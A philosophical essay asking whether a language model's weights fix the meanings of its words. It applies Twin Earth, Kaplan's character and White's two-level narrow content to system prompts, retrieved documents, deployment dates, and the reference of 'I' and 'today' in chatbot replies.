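# Do a language model's weights fix meanings, or only a function from prompts and settings to meanings?

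## Narrow content, Kaplan's character and how a language model is run

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Its output depends on that text and on the model's *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that are set in training and stay the same across conversations until the developer retrains the model. What the resulting sentences are about may also depend on facts found in neither the text nor the weights, such as the date or who is asking. This raises the question of how much of the meaning of a model's words comes from the weights, and how much from the input text and these other facts.

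Since the 1970s, philosophers of mind have debated a question of the same form about people, namely whether the state of a person's brain fixes the contents of that person's thoughts. The *content* of a thought or sentence is the way it represents the world as being, which determines when it is true. The belief that water is liquid at room temperature, for example, is true if a certain substance is liquid under certain conditions, and false otherwise. Many philosophers deny that the brain state fixes content, and some of them have proposed that it fixes a function that can yield different contents in different surroundings. They took the idea from the word "I", whose meaning in English is a single rule that picks out a different person depending on who is speaking. Little published work applies this proposal to language models, with the weights in place of the brain state.

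### Twin Earth

The reason for doubting that brain states fix contents comes from a story in the American philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1975 essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'". In the story, a planet called Twin Earth matches Earth molecule for molecule, down to exact duplicates of its inhabitants, except that it has a different liquid wherever Earth has water. This liquid seems just like water to everyone who drinks it or swims in it, but it has a different chemical structure, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. The year is 1750, and no chemist on either planet can tell the difference. Oscar, on Earth, is a competent user of the word "water", and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, accepts and rejects all the same sentences. But the lakes around Oscar hold H2O, while those around Twin Oscar hold XYZ.

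Putnam held that the two men's words refer to different liquids. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* lays out the reasoning, people in 1750 already used "water" for a natural kind, a sort of stuff whose samples share a hidden nature that explains how they look and behave. The hidden nature of the stuff in Oscar's lakes was H2O, though he had no way of knowing it. Twin Oscar has never seen, drunk or discussed a drop of H2O, so his word can hardly refer to it. The two men are alike in every internal respect, and their words refer to different things. It follows that their internal states do not suffice to settle what their words refer to, or, in Putnam's phrase, "'meanings' just ain't in the head". (A real duplicate of Oscar would have to consist largely of H2O, as Oscar does, which spoils the example slightly. Putnam had others that avoid the trouble, such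 as a swap of aluminium and molybdenum.)

Other philosophers soon moved the argument from words to thoughts. If Twin Oscar's word does not refer to water, he does not believe that water is wet either; he has a belief about XYZ that plays the same part in his life. Tyler Burge added a version in which the difference lies in the linguistic community. A patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis is a disease of the joints. According to Burge, if the same man, physically unchanged, lived in a community where people used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, his belief would have a different content and might well be true.

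Content that depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history is *wide content* (many authors say "broad"). *Narrow content* is content that any exact internal duplicate of the thinker would share. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares narrow content to a penny's shape, which a perfect copy of the penny must share, unlike the property of being in someone's pocket. Oscar's belief that water is wet has wide content, because Twin Oscar is a perfect copy of him but lacks that belief.

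Not everyone accepts the verdict on the two Oscars. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* records the complaint of Eddy Zemach, an early critic, that Putnam simply stipulates that "water" meant H2O before anybody had heard of H2O. The same article reports that experimental philosophers who tested such cases found differing intuitions. The dispute is over whether a word can be tied to a hidden structure before any of its users can detect that structure. Most philosophers who write on the subject think it can. The proposal about functions needs them to be at least partly right, since without wide content the function would have no outputs.

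Narrow content is meant to help explain behaviour. If both Oscars are thirsty, and each has a belief he would express by saying "There is water in that glass", each will reach for the glass. The wide contents of their beliefs differ, but the difference does not seem to help explain what they do. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to defend narrow content in the 1980s, argued that what a thing has the power to cause depends on its internal make-up. An astronaut who lifts a hundred-kilogram weight on the Moon is not thereby stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth, because a fair test puts both in the same place. So if beliefs cause behaviour by virtue of their content, duplicates should share that content. Burge replied that sciences often classify things by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ for pumping waste, for example, would be different organs even if a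 surgeon could swap one for the other. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether the two Oscars have something in common that deserves its own description.

### Kaplan's theory of "I" and "now"

The model for that description came from the logic of indexicals, as Kaplan (1977) calls them in *Demonstratives*. These are words such as "I", "here", "now" and "tomorrow", whose referent depends on the context of use and whose meaning supplies a rule for finding it. Suppose Mary says "I am hungry now" at noon on Monday and John says the same words at nine that evening. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses nearly the same pair.) In one sense they have said the same thing, and in another they have not.

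Kaplan's theory keeps the two senses apart. Each utterance has a *context* of use, which includes a speaker, a time and a place. The *character* of the sentence is the rule that the conventions of English attach to it: take whoever is speaking and whatever time it is, and the result is that this person is hungry at this time. Mary and John use a sentence with one and the same character. Applied to Mary's context the rule gives a *content*, that Mary is hungry at noon on Monday; applied to John's it gives the content that John is hungry at nine on Monday evening. A content is the sort of thing that can be true or false, and it is true or false in a *circumstance of evaluation*, a way the world is or might have been. Mary's content is true in a circumstance in which she skipped breakfast and is hungry at noon, and false in one in which she has just eaten. Kaplan summarises the arrangement as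 a pair of functions:

character: contexts → contents

content: circumstances → extensions

The extension of a sentence is its truth-value, and the extension of a term such as "Mary" is the thing it stands for.

Kaplan distinguishes contexts from circumstances, although both are possible situations. Nobody can truly utter "I do not exist". Yet what Kaplan expresses by uttering it, that Kaplan does not exist, would have been true if his parents had never met. To see this, we identify the speaker from the context, not the circumstance, because Kaplan does not exist in the circumstance and it may contain no speakers at all. Likewise, anyone who understands "I am here now" knows that no one can utter it falsely. But the speaker could have been somewhere else, and Kaplan remarks that he might have been working in his garden.

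On Kaplan's account, a speaker's beliefs cannot change what "I" refers to. A man who is convinced that he is Napoleon still refers to himself when he says "I". Speakers can also know an expression's character without knowing which content they have expressed. Someone who says "here" twice in the dark may not realise that he is in the same place both times. And one content can go with several characters. If John says "You are hungry now" to Mary at noon on Monday, he expresses the same content that Mary would express by saying "I am hungry now" at that moment. Kaplan suggests thinking of character as what a competent user of the language knows, and of content as what the speaker has said on the occasion.

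### From character to narrow content

Kaplan did not treat words like "water" as indexicals. On his account, every word that is not an indexical has a fixed character, a rule that returns the same content in every context. But Putnam had claimed that natural-kind words have an "unnoticed indexical component", because water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff *around here*. If that is even roughly right, the two Oscars are much like Mary and John, who share a rule but apply it in different places. Character was an attractive model for narrow content because it was already a well-understood example of a meaning that two people share, as part of their competence, even though they talk about different things.

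Stephen White (1982) and Fodor, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), turned the comparison into a theory, the *mapping conception* of narrow content. Stich's *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011) sets out Fodor's construction before criticising it. Some condition C, which Twin-Fodor meets because of his relation to Twin Earth, makes his "water"-thoughts concern XYZ. Fodor's brain is the same as his twin's, so if Fodor had met condition C, his own "water"-thoughts would have concerned XYZ, and if Twin-Fodor had grown up in Fodor's place, his would have concerned H2O. The brain state they share therefore pairs condition C with thoughts about XYZ and the conditions on Earth with thoughts about H2O. Extending these pairings to all other possible surroundings gives a function from contexts to wide contents. That function is the thought's narrow content, so two thoughts have the same narrow content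 only if they have the same function.

Fodor uses "context" more broadly than Kaplan does. If a spaceship carried Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, his word "here" would refer to Twin Earth as soon as he landed, but his word "water" would not change its reference, at least not for a long time. If he called a lake of XYZ "water", he would be mistaken. The reference of "here" depends on where Oscar is when he uses the word, whereas the reference of "water" depends on the environment in which he acquired it. Fodor's contexts have to cover both, while White kept them apart in a theory with two levels.

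Critics have objected that a function of this kind has no truth conditions of its own, that nobody can put it into words, and that the theory doesn't explain how to find it. Fodor later gave up narrow content. According to Brook and Stainton's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997), he replaced it in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) with the view that content consists in causal or lawlike relations between mind and world, and dismissed Twin Earth cases, arguing that they do not occur in our world or any world much like it.

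### One run of a language model

To apply White's and Fodor's idea to language models, which neither was writing about, we need to know which parts of a running model stay fixed and which vary. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer its customers, and a customer types "Is my branch open today?" Before the model computes anything, the bank's software puts together the *input text*, which is every token the model reads in the run. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) The input text usually begins with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from the bank, such as to be polite and to discuss only the bank's services. *Retrieved documents* may follow, which are documents a search program has fetched because they seem relevant, such as a page of opening hours. The customer's message comes next. In a longer exchange, the input text also includes the earlier messages, the results of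 any tools the model has used, and the model's previous replies. All of this goes into the model as one sequence.

A table, which is part of the weights, first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. At this stage the token "branch" has the same vector that it would have in a gardening manual. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token from the token's own vector and those of the tokens before it. The weights determine how much each earlier token counts and how the mixture is transformed. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. After a few layers, the hidden state for "branch" in the customer's question differs from the one in the gardening manual, because the words about accounts and loans in the system prompt have affected it. From the last token's final hidden state, the model computes a probability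 for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

None of this changes the weights. The next customer's conversation starts from exactly the same numbers. (Products that appear to remember their users typically store notes and put them into the next input text.)

A run also has a *deployment setting* and a *training history*, neither of which is part of the computation. The deployment setting is the date, the user, the place, the connected tools and the linguistic community, whether or not the input text mentions them. If nothing in the input text gives the date, the date has made no difference to any hidden state, yet "today" in the customer's question still refers to a particular day. The training history is the causal process that produced the weights, including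 the world in which people wrote the training text. Putnam's story applies here almost unchanged. Suppose that developers on Twin Earth trained a model on everything people there had written before they had any chemistry, and developers on Earth did the same with the matching texts here. The two bodies of text would be identical letter for letter, and the same training procedure would produce the same weights. If Putnam is right about the Oscars, and if a model's words refer to anything at all, there is a case for saying that "water" refers to XYZ in the Twin Earth model's output and to H2O in the Earth model's.

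That example is as fanciful as the original, but duplicates in different *deployment settings* are common, so Fodor's later reason for ignoring such cases is a poor guide to language models. A developer can run copies of one set of weights on thousands of machines. Two customers in different towns may send the same question about "my branch" on the same morning, and if nothing in the input text names the town, every hidden state that the model computes for the question will match, apart from small rounding differences. "My branch" still refers to a different building in each case. Unlike the Oscars, these copies share a training history, so the example supports a difference in what "my branch" refers to, but not in what "water" refers to.

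Besides supplying a missing date or address, the input text can give a familiar word a new role. Suppose the bank's system prompt defines "branch" as any day on which the bank is closed. A capable model may then answer "Is Monday a branch?" by saying whether the bank is closed on Mondays. This is an example of *in-context learning*, in which the input text alone changes how a model treats a task or a word, while the weights stay the same. The rule changes the hidden states, but has no effect on later conversations that don't include it. Input text that gives a familiar word a new role, whether by a stated rule or by examples, is a *redefinition*. The word's *pretrained meaning* is the role it has for the model when nothing redefines it.

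In-context learning also shows that comparing weights to brains involves a choice about what to treat as fixed. Reading leaves some trace in a person's brain, so on Fodor's picture it changes the person's internal state and may thereby change the function, whereas a model's weights are the same before and after it processes a text. Treating the weights as the fixed part therefore means counting as context much of what, in a human, would count as a change in the thinker.

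The proposal is that a trained model's weights fix a function, the *weight-fixed function*, which takes a training history, an input text and a deployment setting and returns the contents of the model's words. If a line in a system prompt can make "branch" a word for a day of the week, do the weights contribute much to what the model's words mean?

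## Which parts of a deployment count as context

The word "context" in this proposal comes from Kaplan, but a prompt may not be a context in his sense. What we count as context affects how much is left for the weights to contribute.

### Facts about a run and text about a run

In Kaplan's theory, the rules for "I", "here" and "today" apply to the actual speaker, place and time of an utterance, whether or not anyone has them in mind. A man who thinks he is Napoleon therefore still refers to himself when he says "I".

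The weights help determine how much a line of input text matters, but not how much the date matters, because the text has an effect only through the hidden states that the model computes from it. If the bank's system prompt is too long and the software cuts off the last line before the model reads it, that line has no effect on the reply. If the model does read the line but the weights give it little influence on later tokens, its effect will be small.

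In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt uses "co-text" for the text around a word and "context" for the whole situation in which people use the word, including the co-text. He argues that language models have access only to co-text and compute relations within it. He concludes that they do not understand meaning, but he grants that co-text makes up remarkably well for the missing context, because the people who wrote the training text were using language in real situations. His distinction is useful even to someone who rejects that conclusion.

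Input text affects the meaning of a model's words in at least three ways. One is disambiguation, or settling which meaning a word has. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives the example "A bat is stuck in the window", which may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If the customer has been writing about cricket, the model will probably continue as if the word were the cricketing one. The philosopher John Perry calls this a "pre-semantic" use of context. A character is a rule that belongs to a word with a particular meaning, so we have to know which word it is before we can apply the rule. The line that makes "branch" mean a day of closure belongs here too, except that it adds a meaning English does not supply. In Kaplan's terms, that line helps determine which sentence the model has produced and is not part of the context.

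Context also supplies things to refer back to. In "Sita dropped the plate. It shattered", "it" refers to the plate because the previous sentence mentioned one. Likewise, if the customer pastes in a letter and the model replies that "this document is out of date", "this document" refers to the letter.

The remaining job is to give evidence about the deployment setting, as when the system prompt contains the date or the customer's town. A single line can do more than one job. For example, "The customer banks at the Leeds branch" is evidence about the customer and also gives later uses of "the branch" something to refer back to.

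Lines in a prompt differ in what follows if they are false. A definition sets how a word is used, so it can't be false in the ordinary way. A line that supplies a referent can be false without doing much harm. If a customer writes that her cousin Anna manages the Leeds branch, but Anna works in York, "she" in the model's reply still refers to Anna. A false line that serves as evidence is likely to make the model write something false.

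### A wrong date in the system prompt

Suppose the bank's software puts the date into the system prompt but failed to update it overnight, so the prompt gives Sunday 1 March when it is now Monday 2 March. A retrieved page of opening hours shows that the branch is closed on Sundays. The customer asks "Is my branch open today?", and the model answers "No, your branch is closed today."

By Kaplan's rule, the model's "today" refers to the day of the utterance, which is Monday, so the reply is false. This seems right. A customer who stays at home on Monday because of the reply has a fair complaint. If "today" had referred to Sunday, the bank could answer that the reply was true. The model might also add "Today is Sunday 1 March." If the system prompt fixed the referent of "today", that sentence would be true because it matches the system prompt, yet anyone with a calendar would correct it.

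A person who loses track of the days on holiday can make the same mistake. If they say on Monday that the shops are closed today, believing it is Sunday, they have said something false about Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "today" among the most studied indexicals. Kaplan distinguishes words like this, whose rules are enough to find the referent, from demonstratives such as "this" and "that", which also need a pointing gesture or an intention. The distinction matters for language models because the rule for "today" requires a time of utterance but does not seem to require anything in the speaker's mind.

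So the date line is evidence. It explains why the model wrote "closed" rather than "open", but the deployment setting determines which day the sentence is about.

Developers sometimes put a false date in a system prompt on purpose. A teacher might set up a model to play a newspaper seller in Southampton, with a system prompt that gives the date as 10 April 1912. If the model writes "The Titanic sails today", no pupil will object that the ship sank long ago, because the date line sets up a pretence in which "today" refers to a day in 1912. The system prompt could be word for word the same if the teacher had entered the date by accident, and every hidden state would then be the same too. So whether the line counts as evidence or as part of a pretence depends on what the people around the model are doing with it. That is a fact about the deployment setting, and the model may not be able to work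 it out.

### Answering machines

Philosophers faced a similar problem before chatbots existed. Someone records "I am not here now" on an answering machine and goes out. By Kaplan's rules, this sentence is false whenever anyone utters it, for the same reason that "I am here now" is always true when uttered. But callers who hear the message seem to learn something true. Kozyreva credits the puzzle to Alan Sidelle and traces it to the assumption that people produce an utterance in the same context that fixes what its words refer to.

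In work published in 1998, Stefano Predelli gave up that assumption. He held that the relevant context is the one the speaker intends. The person who recorded the message intended callers to interpret it as of the time they called, so "now" refers to that time. Suppose a man writes "I am not here now" for his wife, whom he expects at five, and leaves home at eight in the morning. If she is late and reads the note at ten that night, then on Predelli's view "now" still refers to five o'clock, the time the man had in mind.

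Others explain the shift differently. *Shifty Characters* argues that recording devices bring special contexts with them, and that regular use of indexicals on such devices becomes part of the conventions of language. Åkerman gives a pragmatic account, in which the shift is not part of the words' meanings. Still others keep Kaplan's rule and treat the recorded "now" as a kind of pointing, like "this time". *On detonating the metasemantics of indexicals in answering machine cases* raises a difficulty for theories that start from the act of speaking, because it is unclear whether someone who leaves a note that he is out "says" so when he writes it, each time someone reads it, or for as long as it hangs on the door.

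A customer may also not read a chatbot's Monday reply until Tuesday. The obvious convention is that "today" refers to the day the reply was written, as in a letter. Chat products that print a time beside each message make this convention easy to follow.

I don't think Predelli's view, applied with care, reverses the verdict on the wrong date, even though the system prompt supplies Sunday as the context. Predelli was not discussing language models, but on his view the context that counts is the one somebody intends. A person who wrongly believes that it is Sunday still intends "today" to refer to the current day, and the bank similarly meant the line to contain the current date.

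 For the newspaper seller the intended context really is 10 April 1912, and the view gives the different verdict that it should.

The view is hard to apply to chatbots because it requires somebody to have the intention. Nobody at the bank has thought about this particular reply, and it is an open question whether the model has intentions at all. *Shifty Characters* has an advantage here because it relies on convention, which needs only a regular practice among the people who use the device.

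### Who "I" refers to

A language model offers several candidates for the speaker.

The customer's "I" is easy to interpret because the software that assembles the input text puts a header before each message, marking it as part of the system prompt, the user's or the model's own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) isolates the effect of these headers by placing the same text under each one. In one task the model has to name the writer, and in another it plays a game in which the correct move depends on who wrote the message. But a header only records who wrote a message, and the record can be wrong. A developer can write a sentence and put it under the model's header, just as the bank's software can insert the wrong date. Even a correct header doesn't settle what sort of thing the model's "I" refers to.

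Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of the candidates, if any, is a mind. They report that David Chalmers rejects the model itself, meaning the architecture together with its weights, for three reasons: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conversations to have a coherent set of beliefs and desires. A point about language also counts against the model. Suppose that at one moment it writes "I have looked up your branch" to one customer and "I have not looked anything up" to another. If "I" referred to the weights both times, the two sentences would contradict each other, but they don't. A particular machine is no better a candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can serve many conversations at once.

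Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post about the dispute, compares such an entity to an online shopping cart, which a shopper can fill and return to although no single machine implements it. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the "virtual instance", which is one model as it runs in one conversation. The two views differ when a product switches models partway through. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had to rhyme a line with one ending in "grab it". An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the new line. If a second model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have had to compute its own hidden states from the transcript, and might have finished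 with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession.

Suppose that after a switch the new model writes "I told you earlier that the branch was closed." This is true if "I" refers to the thread and false if it refers to the virtual instance. Customers would presumably accept it as true, which supports the first reading. But this concerns the word "I" and has little bearing on where the minds are.

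Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend a further candidate, the character that a model simulates. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that the companion users seem to meet is an illusion, since a different machine may process each step. Keeling and Street reply that a character arises between the user and the model, each of which models the other, and that the conversation records it, so several models can sustain one character. They compare such a character with a Ruthless Queen played by Roberta in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. They say the Queen has no mind of her own, because Roberta's mind explains the Queen's behaviour better. They argue that no such explanation is available for a chatbot, and that a character's mental states are real if we need them to predict the conversation efficiently.

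If "I" refers to a character, input text can change that character, whereas a date line can't change the date. Suppose the bank's system prompt describes the assistant as Ada, who is patient and grew up in Leeds. The line about patience may help to make Ada patient. But no thread grew up anywhere, so "I grew up in Leeds" looks false unless customer and bank are both pretending. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI to identify with a different thing, such as a persona or a whole family of models, can change how it acts as much as giving it different goals. This is weak evidence that the reference of "I" changes, because a man who thinks he is Napoleon also acts differently, and his "I" still refers to him.

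That leaves the operator, in this case the bank. When the model writes "We open at nine", "we" refers to the bank. But a human clerk who says "I will refund the fee" refers to herself, even if she commits the bank to the refund. Likewise, if the chatbot refers to anything with "I", it refers to itself. In *What "I" Means, Technically*, anotherpanacea correctly observes that the chatbot says "I" because of a design decision, but deciding that a machine should use a word does not make someone the word's referent.

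The thread seems to be the best of these answers for ordinary sentences, although Beckmann and Butlin report Murray Shanahan's suggestion that what the model's "I" refers to may vary with context. If "I" refers to the thread, then, like "my branch", it can refer to different things in two copies of the model that receive identical input text.

### Names, "here" and "last year" in retrieved documents

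Suppose the bank's search program fetches a notice that somebody at the Leeds branch wrote in November 2024: "We moved here last year. Ask for Priya Shah." The bank has one employee called Priya Shah in Leeds and another in York. The name in the notice refers to the one in Leeds, because the writer meant her.

An example in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) suggests that the name keeps that reference when the model repeats it. Luke, a student who has never heard of the logician Peano, reads a sentence falsely saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. (Gödel proved it.) Luke then texts the same claim to a friend. His text is a false claim about Peano, although the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Reading one sentence was enough to connect him to other people's use of the name. If a model can be in Luke's position,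 the notice connects it to the Priya Shah in Leeds, even if her name never occurred in its training text.

The tokens may not identify the writer. A notice from York with the same wording would give the model the same hidden states, but the name would refer to the other woman. So a document's source is part of the deployment setting. If the search program fetches both notices and the model merges them into one description of "Priya Shah", there may be no fact about which woman the reply describes.

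Copying a name normally preserves its content, but copying an indexical such as "last year" preserves only its character. In the notice, "last year" refers to 2023. If the model copies "We moved here last year" without quotation marks into a reply in March 2026, the phrase refers to 2025 and the reply is false. To preserve the original content, the model has to change the words, for example to "in 2023", and for that it needs the date of the notice. If the software has stripped out the date, the model can only guess, even though "last year" in the notice still refers to 2023.

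"Here" and "now" don't always refer to the speaker's own place and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals* gives the examples of a speaker who points at a map and says "Next week, I'll be here", and a historian who writes that Washington "now" needed to cross the Delaware. A search program that extracts a page's text but drops the map removes the evidence a reader would need to interpret "here".

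*Un-considering Contextual Information* (2025) tests how models interpret indexicals inside a text. In one story, the narrator, Stephen, reports that his friend Adam "thinks that I will get good grades", and the model has to identify who will get good grades. In English the answer is Stephen, but in some languages, such as Amharic, the word for "I" in such a report can refer to Adam. A model that answers "Adam" has misread the story, but its mistake does not change what Stephen's "I" refers to. Tests like this measure how well a model recovers references that the author's context has settled.

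### Whether a model's words refer at all

All of this assumes that a model's words refer to something, which some philosophers deny. Mandelkern and Linzen introduce the dispute by imagining ants that happen to trace the sentence about Peano in the sand. The ants' pattern is not about Peano. A sceptic thinks a language model's words do not refer either, since the model has only ever dealt with strings of symbols.

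Mandelkern and Linzen answer that Luke's word doesn't get its reference from this kind of contact either. It refers because Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" leads back, through a chain of speakers, to the man himself. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms by "elm", partly because they defer to experts. The strings in a model's training text have the same sort of history, which counts even if the model has no access to it. The remaining question is whether a model belongs to the linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen treat its ordinary conversation as evidence that it does, but not as proof. They address only whether the model's words refer, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

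In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) also look to external links, but hold that existing theories of this type are modelled too closely on human beings. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. Nothing in the program's roughly 150,000 connections explains why the number is about her creditworthiness. Their explanation starts from the program's causal history, which includes millions of cases that human assessors had scored. SmartCredit clearly needs an adapted theory because its output is a bare number, but the need is less clear for a chatbot, which produces words that people were already using.

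Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the words of language models have no meaning, and their argument does not depend on a lack of contact with things. In their example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about one. They think most people would judge her statement false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", and her hearers' natural interpretation did not. The same applies to pronouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could be either woman, and if a model without intentions produces the text, there is no fact about which. More generally, they argue that any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and that only a speaker's intentions can determine which conventions apply on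 an occasion. Since they think models lack the relevant intentions, they conclude that nothing a model writes has a literal meaning.

On this view the bank's reply about Monday has no truth conditions, so it is not false, and the function the weights fix never returns a content. Defenders of reference have several responses, some stronger than others.

One response is to point to states that resemble intentions, such as the "rabbit" feature. Beckmann and Butlin note that this feature forms before the action, guides it and brings it about. But the feature concerns which word to write, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument requires an intention about what a word refers to, so this evidence does not address their claim.

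Deference is more promising. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that if Sita merely overhears the sentence and reports that "someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", her word "bat" takes its meaning from the earlier speaker, though they think people rarely speak this way. A model that repeats a retrieved notice is often in a similar position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still reject deference as a general substitute for intentions, and a critic may add that deferring is itself an attitude. Koch argues that many expressions in the output of current models do refer. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that no referring intention lies behind ChatGPT's names, even remotely, so reading its output is like finding messages in sheep's livers. They disagree about whether training on people's texts counts as picking up a name from them, as Luke did.

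Inheritance from earlier authors cannot fully explain what a model's words refer to. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, and argues that it fails to account for novel reference. The wrong-date case is a simple example. Nobody who contributed to the training text was referring to this particular Monday when they wrote "today". If the model's "today" refers to it, the English rule for the word must apply on this occasion, and the deployment setting must supply the day.

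The need for intentions also looks weakest here, because once the word is English, its rule leaves the speaker nothing to choose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it takes an intention to make the word English. One could answer that the bank set up the model to serve customers in English, and that this practice, like the conventions for answering machines, settles the language without any intention in the machine. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of Sita's "bat" doesn't rule this out, since a practice may settle which language is in use and still leave an ambiguous word unsettled.

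Someone unconvinced can still ask what the weights contribute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that models' outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. The function fixed by the weights could then return the content that a competent reader who knew the deployment setting would take the words to have. On that reading, the customer who stayed at home on Monday still had a false belief about the branch, and it is still reasonable to ask how much of that belief was due to the weights, how much to the stale date and how much to the day being Monday.

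## How weights, input text and setting jointly fix a content

To say how much the weights contributed to the bank customer's false belief, we need to write out the function that combines the weights with the input text and the setting. White's version of the mapping conception is a better starting point than Fodor's because it distinguishes two kinds of context.

### White's two levels

White set out his version in "Partial Character and the Language of Thought" (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a *partial character* as a function that takes a *context of acquisition*, the surroundings in which a thinker acquired a concept, and returns a second function. The second function takes a *context of occurrence*, the surroundings in which the thinker has the thought, and returns a wide content.

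Suppose Oscar thinks "There is water here." His context of acquisition is Earth, so the first step returns a function that maps any place to the content that there is H2O at that place. If a spaceship has put him beside a lake on Twin Earth, the second step returns the content that there is H2O in that lake, which is false. Twin Oscar, standing next to him, thinks the same words, but his thought is that there is XYZ in the lake, which is true. The two men have the same partial character and the same context of occurrence, and differ only in their contexts of acquisition.

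White's two steps reduce to Fodor's single step if "context" covers both the thinker's present surroundings and his history. We apply the partial character to this larger context, then apply the result to the same context again. This gives the same contents, but it doesn't show which facts matter at which step. That distinction is useful for a language model because the facts change at different times. A developer may train the weights once, a company may keep the same system prompt for months, and the date changes every day.

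Applied to a model, White's scheme needs one more level, for the input text:

F_W(h)(p)(d) = content

Here F_W takes the training history h, the input text p and the deployment setting d, in that order, and W is the weights. F_W(h) is a function from input texts. F_W(h)(p) is a function from deployment settings to contents, which is a character in Kaplan's sense. F_W(h)(p)(d) is a content, which is true or false depending on how things are. This notation applies White's idea, but he did not propose it.

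The function is defined only for training histories that would have produced W, such as the matching histories on Earth and Twin Earth. If the developer retrains the model, the weights change and so may the function. We also have to specify which sentence we are asking about, since the same input text can lead to different replies. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, includes the expression as an input, holding that narrow meaning determines a function from expressions and contexts of utterance to referents and truth-values.

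Block writes that narrow meaning *determines* a function, and a model's weights also determine one. If someone reorders the units inside a layer and moves their connections with them, the list of numbers changes but the outputs stay the same. So different sets of weights can determine the same function, and we could not identify the weights from the function alone.

### Words acquired during a conversation

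A model may acquire some of its words in conversation rather than in training. Suppose a customer of the bank types "My cat Biscuit has chewed up my card" and the model replies that it is sorry to hear about Biscuit. Nothing in the training text was about this cat. If the model's word "Biscuit" refers to her, it does so because of the customer's message, which is therefore the context of acquisition for that word.

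We can test this as we tested Oscar's "water" and "here", by changing the surroundings and seeing which words change their reference. Suppose the customer hands her phone to her brother, who also has a cat called Biscuit but hasn't mentioned it. He asks when the new card will come, and the model writes "You should have it by Friday. Please keep it away from Biscuit." "You" now refers to the brother, just as "here" changed its reference, but "Biscuit", like "water", still refers to the same thing as before, his sister's cat.

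As with Priya Shah's name in the notice, the words alone don't identify the referent. It also depends on who typed the message and which cat she meant. White would assign those facts to acquisition, whereas the date matters only to occurrence. F_W puts them all into d, so d has to include facts about the whole run, not just the moment of the reply. We could split d in two, but the example below doesn't require that.

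The model has the name "Biscuit" only while the customer's message stays in the input text. If the bank's software carries a note about the cat into the next conversation, the model acquires the name again in a new context, and the note links the name back to the customer.

Redefinitions are also contexts of acquisition, but many of them need less help from the setting. When a system prompt redefines one familiar word using another, the second word already has a meaning for the model, and the first word takes on that meaning.

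### Two input texts and two dates

Suppose a firm whose working week starts on Wednesday runs an assistant for its staff, who all know the firm's slang. One input text, p0, is ordinary. Another, p1, adds one line to the system prompt, explaining that "Monday" is the firm's name for Wednesday. Neither text gives the date. The model has the same training history in both cases and writes "Today is Monday" each time. By the usual calendar, 7 December 2026 is a Monday and 9 December 2026 is a Wednesday.

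| Input text | Run on 7 December 2026 | Run on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| p0 (ordinary) | that 7 December 2026 is a Monday: **true** | that 9 December 2026 is a Monday: **false** |
| p1 ("Monday" is the firm's name for Wednesday) | that 7 December 2026 is a Wednesday: **false** | that 9 December 2026 is a Wednesday: **true** |

Each row gives a character, F_W(h)(p0) or F_W(h)(p1), applied to two dates. Neither input text mentions the date, so the model computes the same hidden states for each text on both days. The rule for "today" is the same in all four cells, and the content changes along a row only because "today" refers to a different day.

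The difference between the rows comes from "Monday", which has a constant character because it is not an indexical. The line in p1 replaces that character with another constant one, which gives the whole sentence a new character. It doesn't make "Monday" sensitive to context in the way that "today" is. The date cannot change the sentence's character, because it only supplies an input to it.

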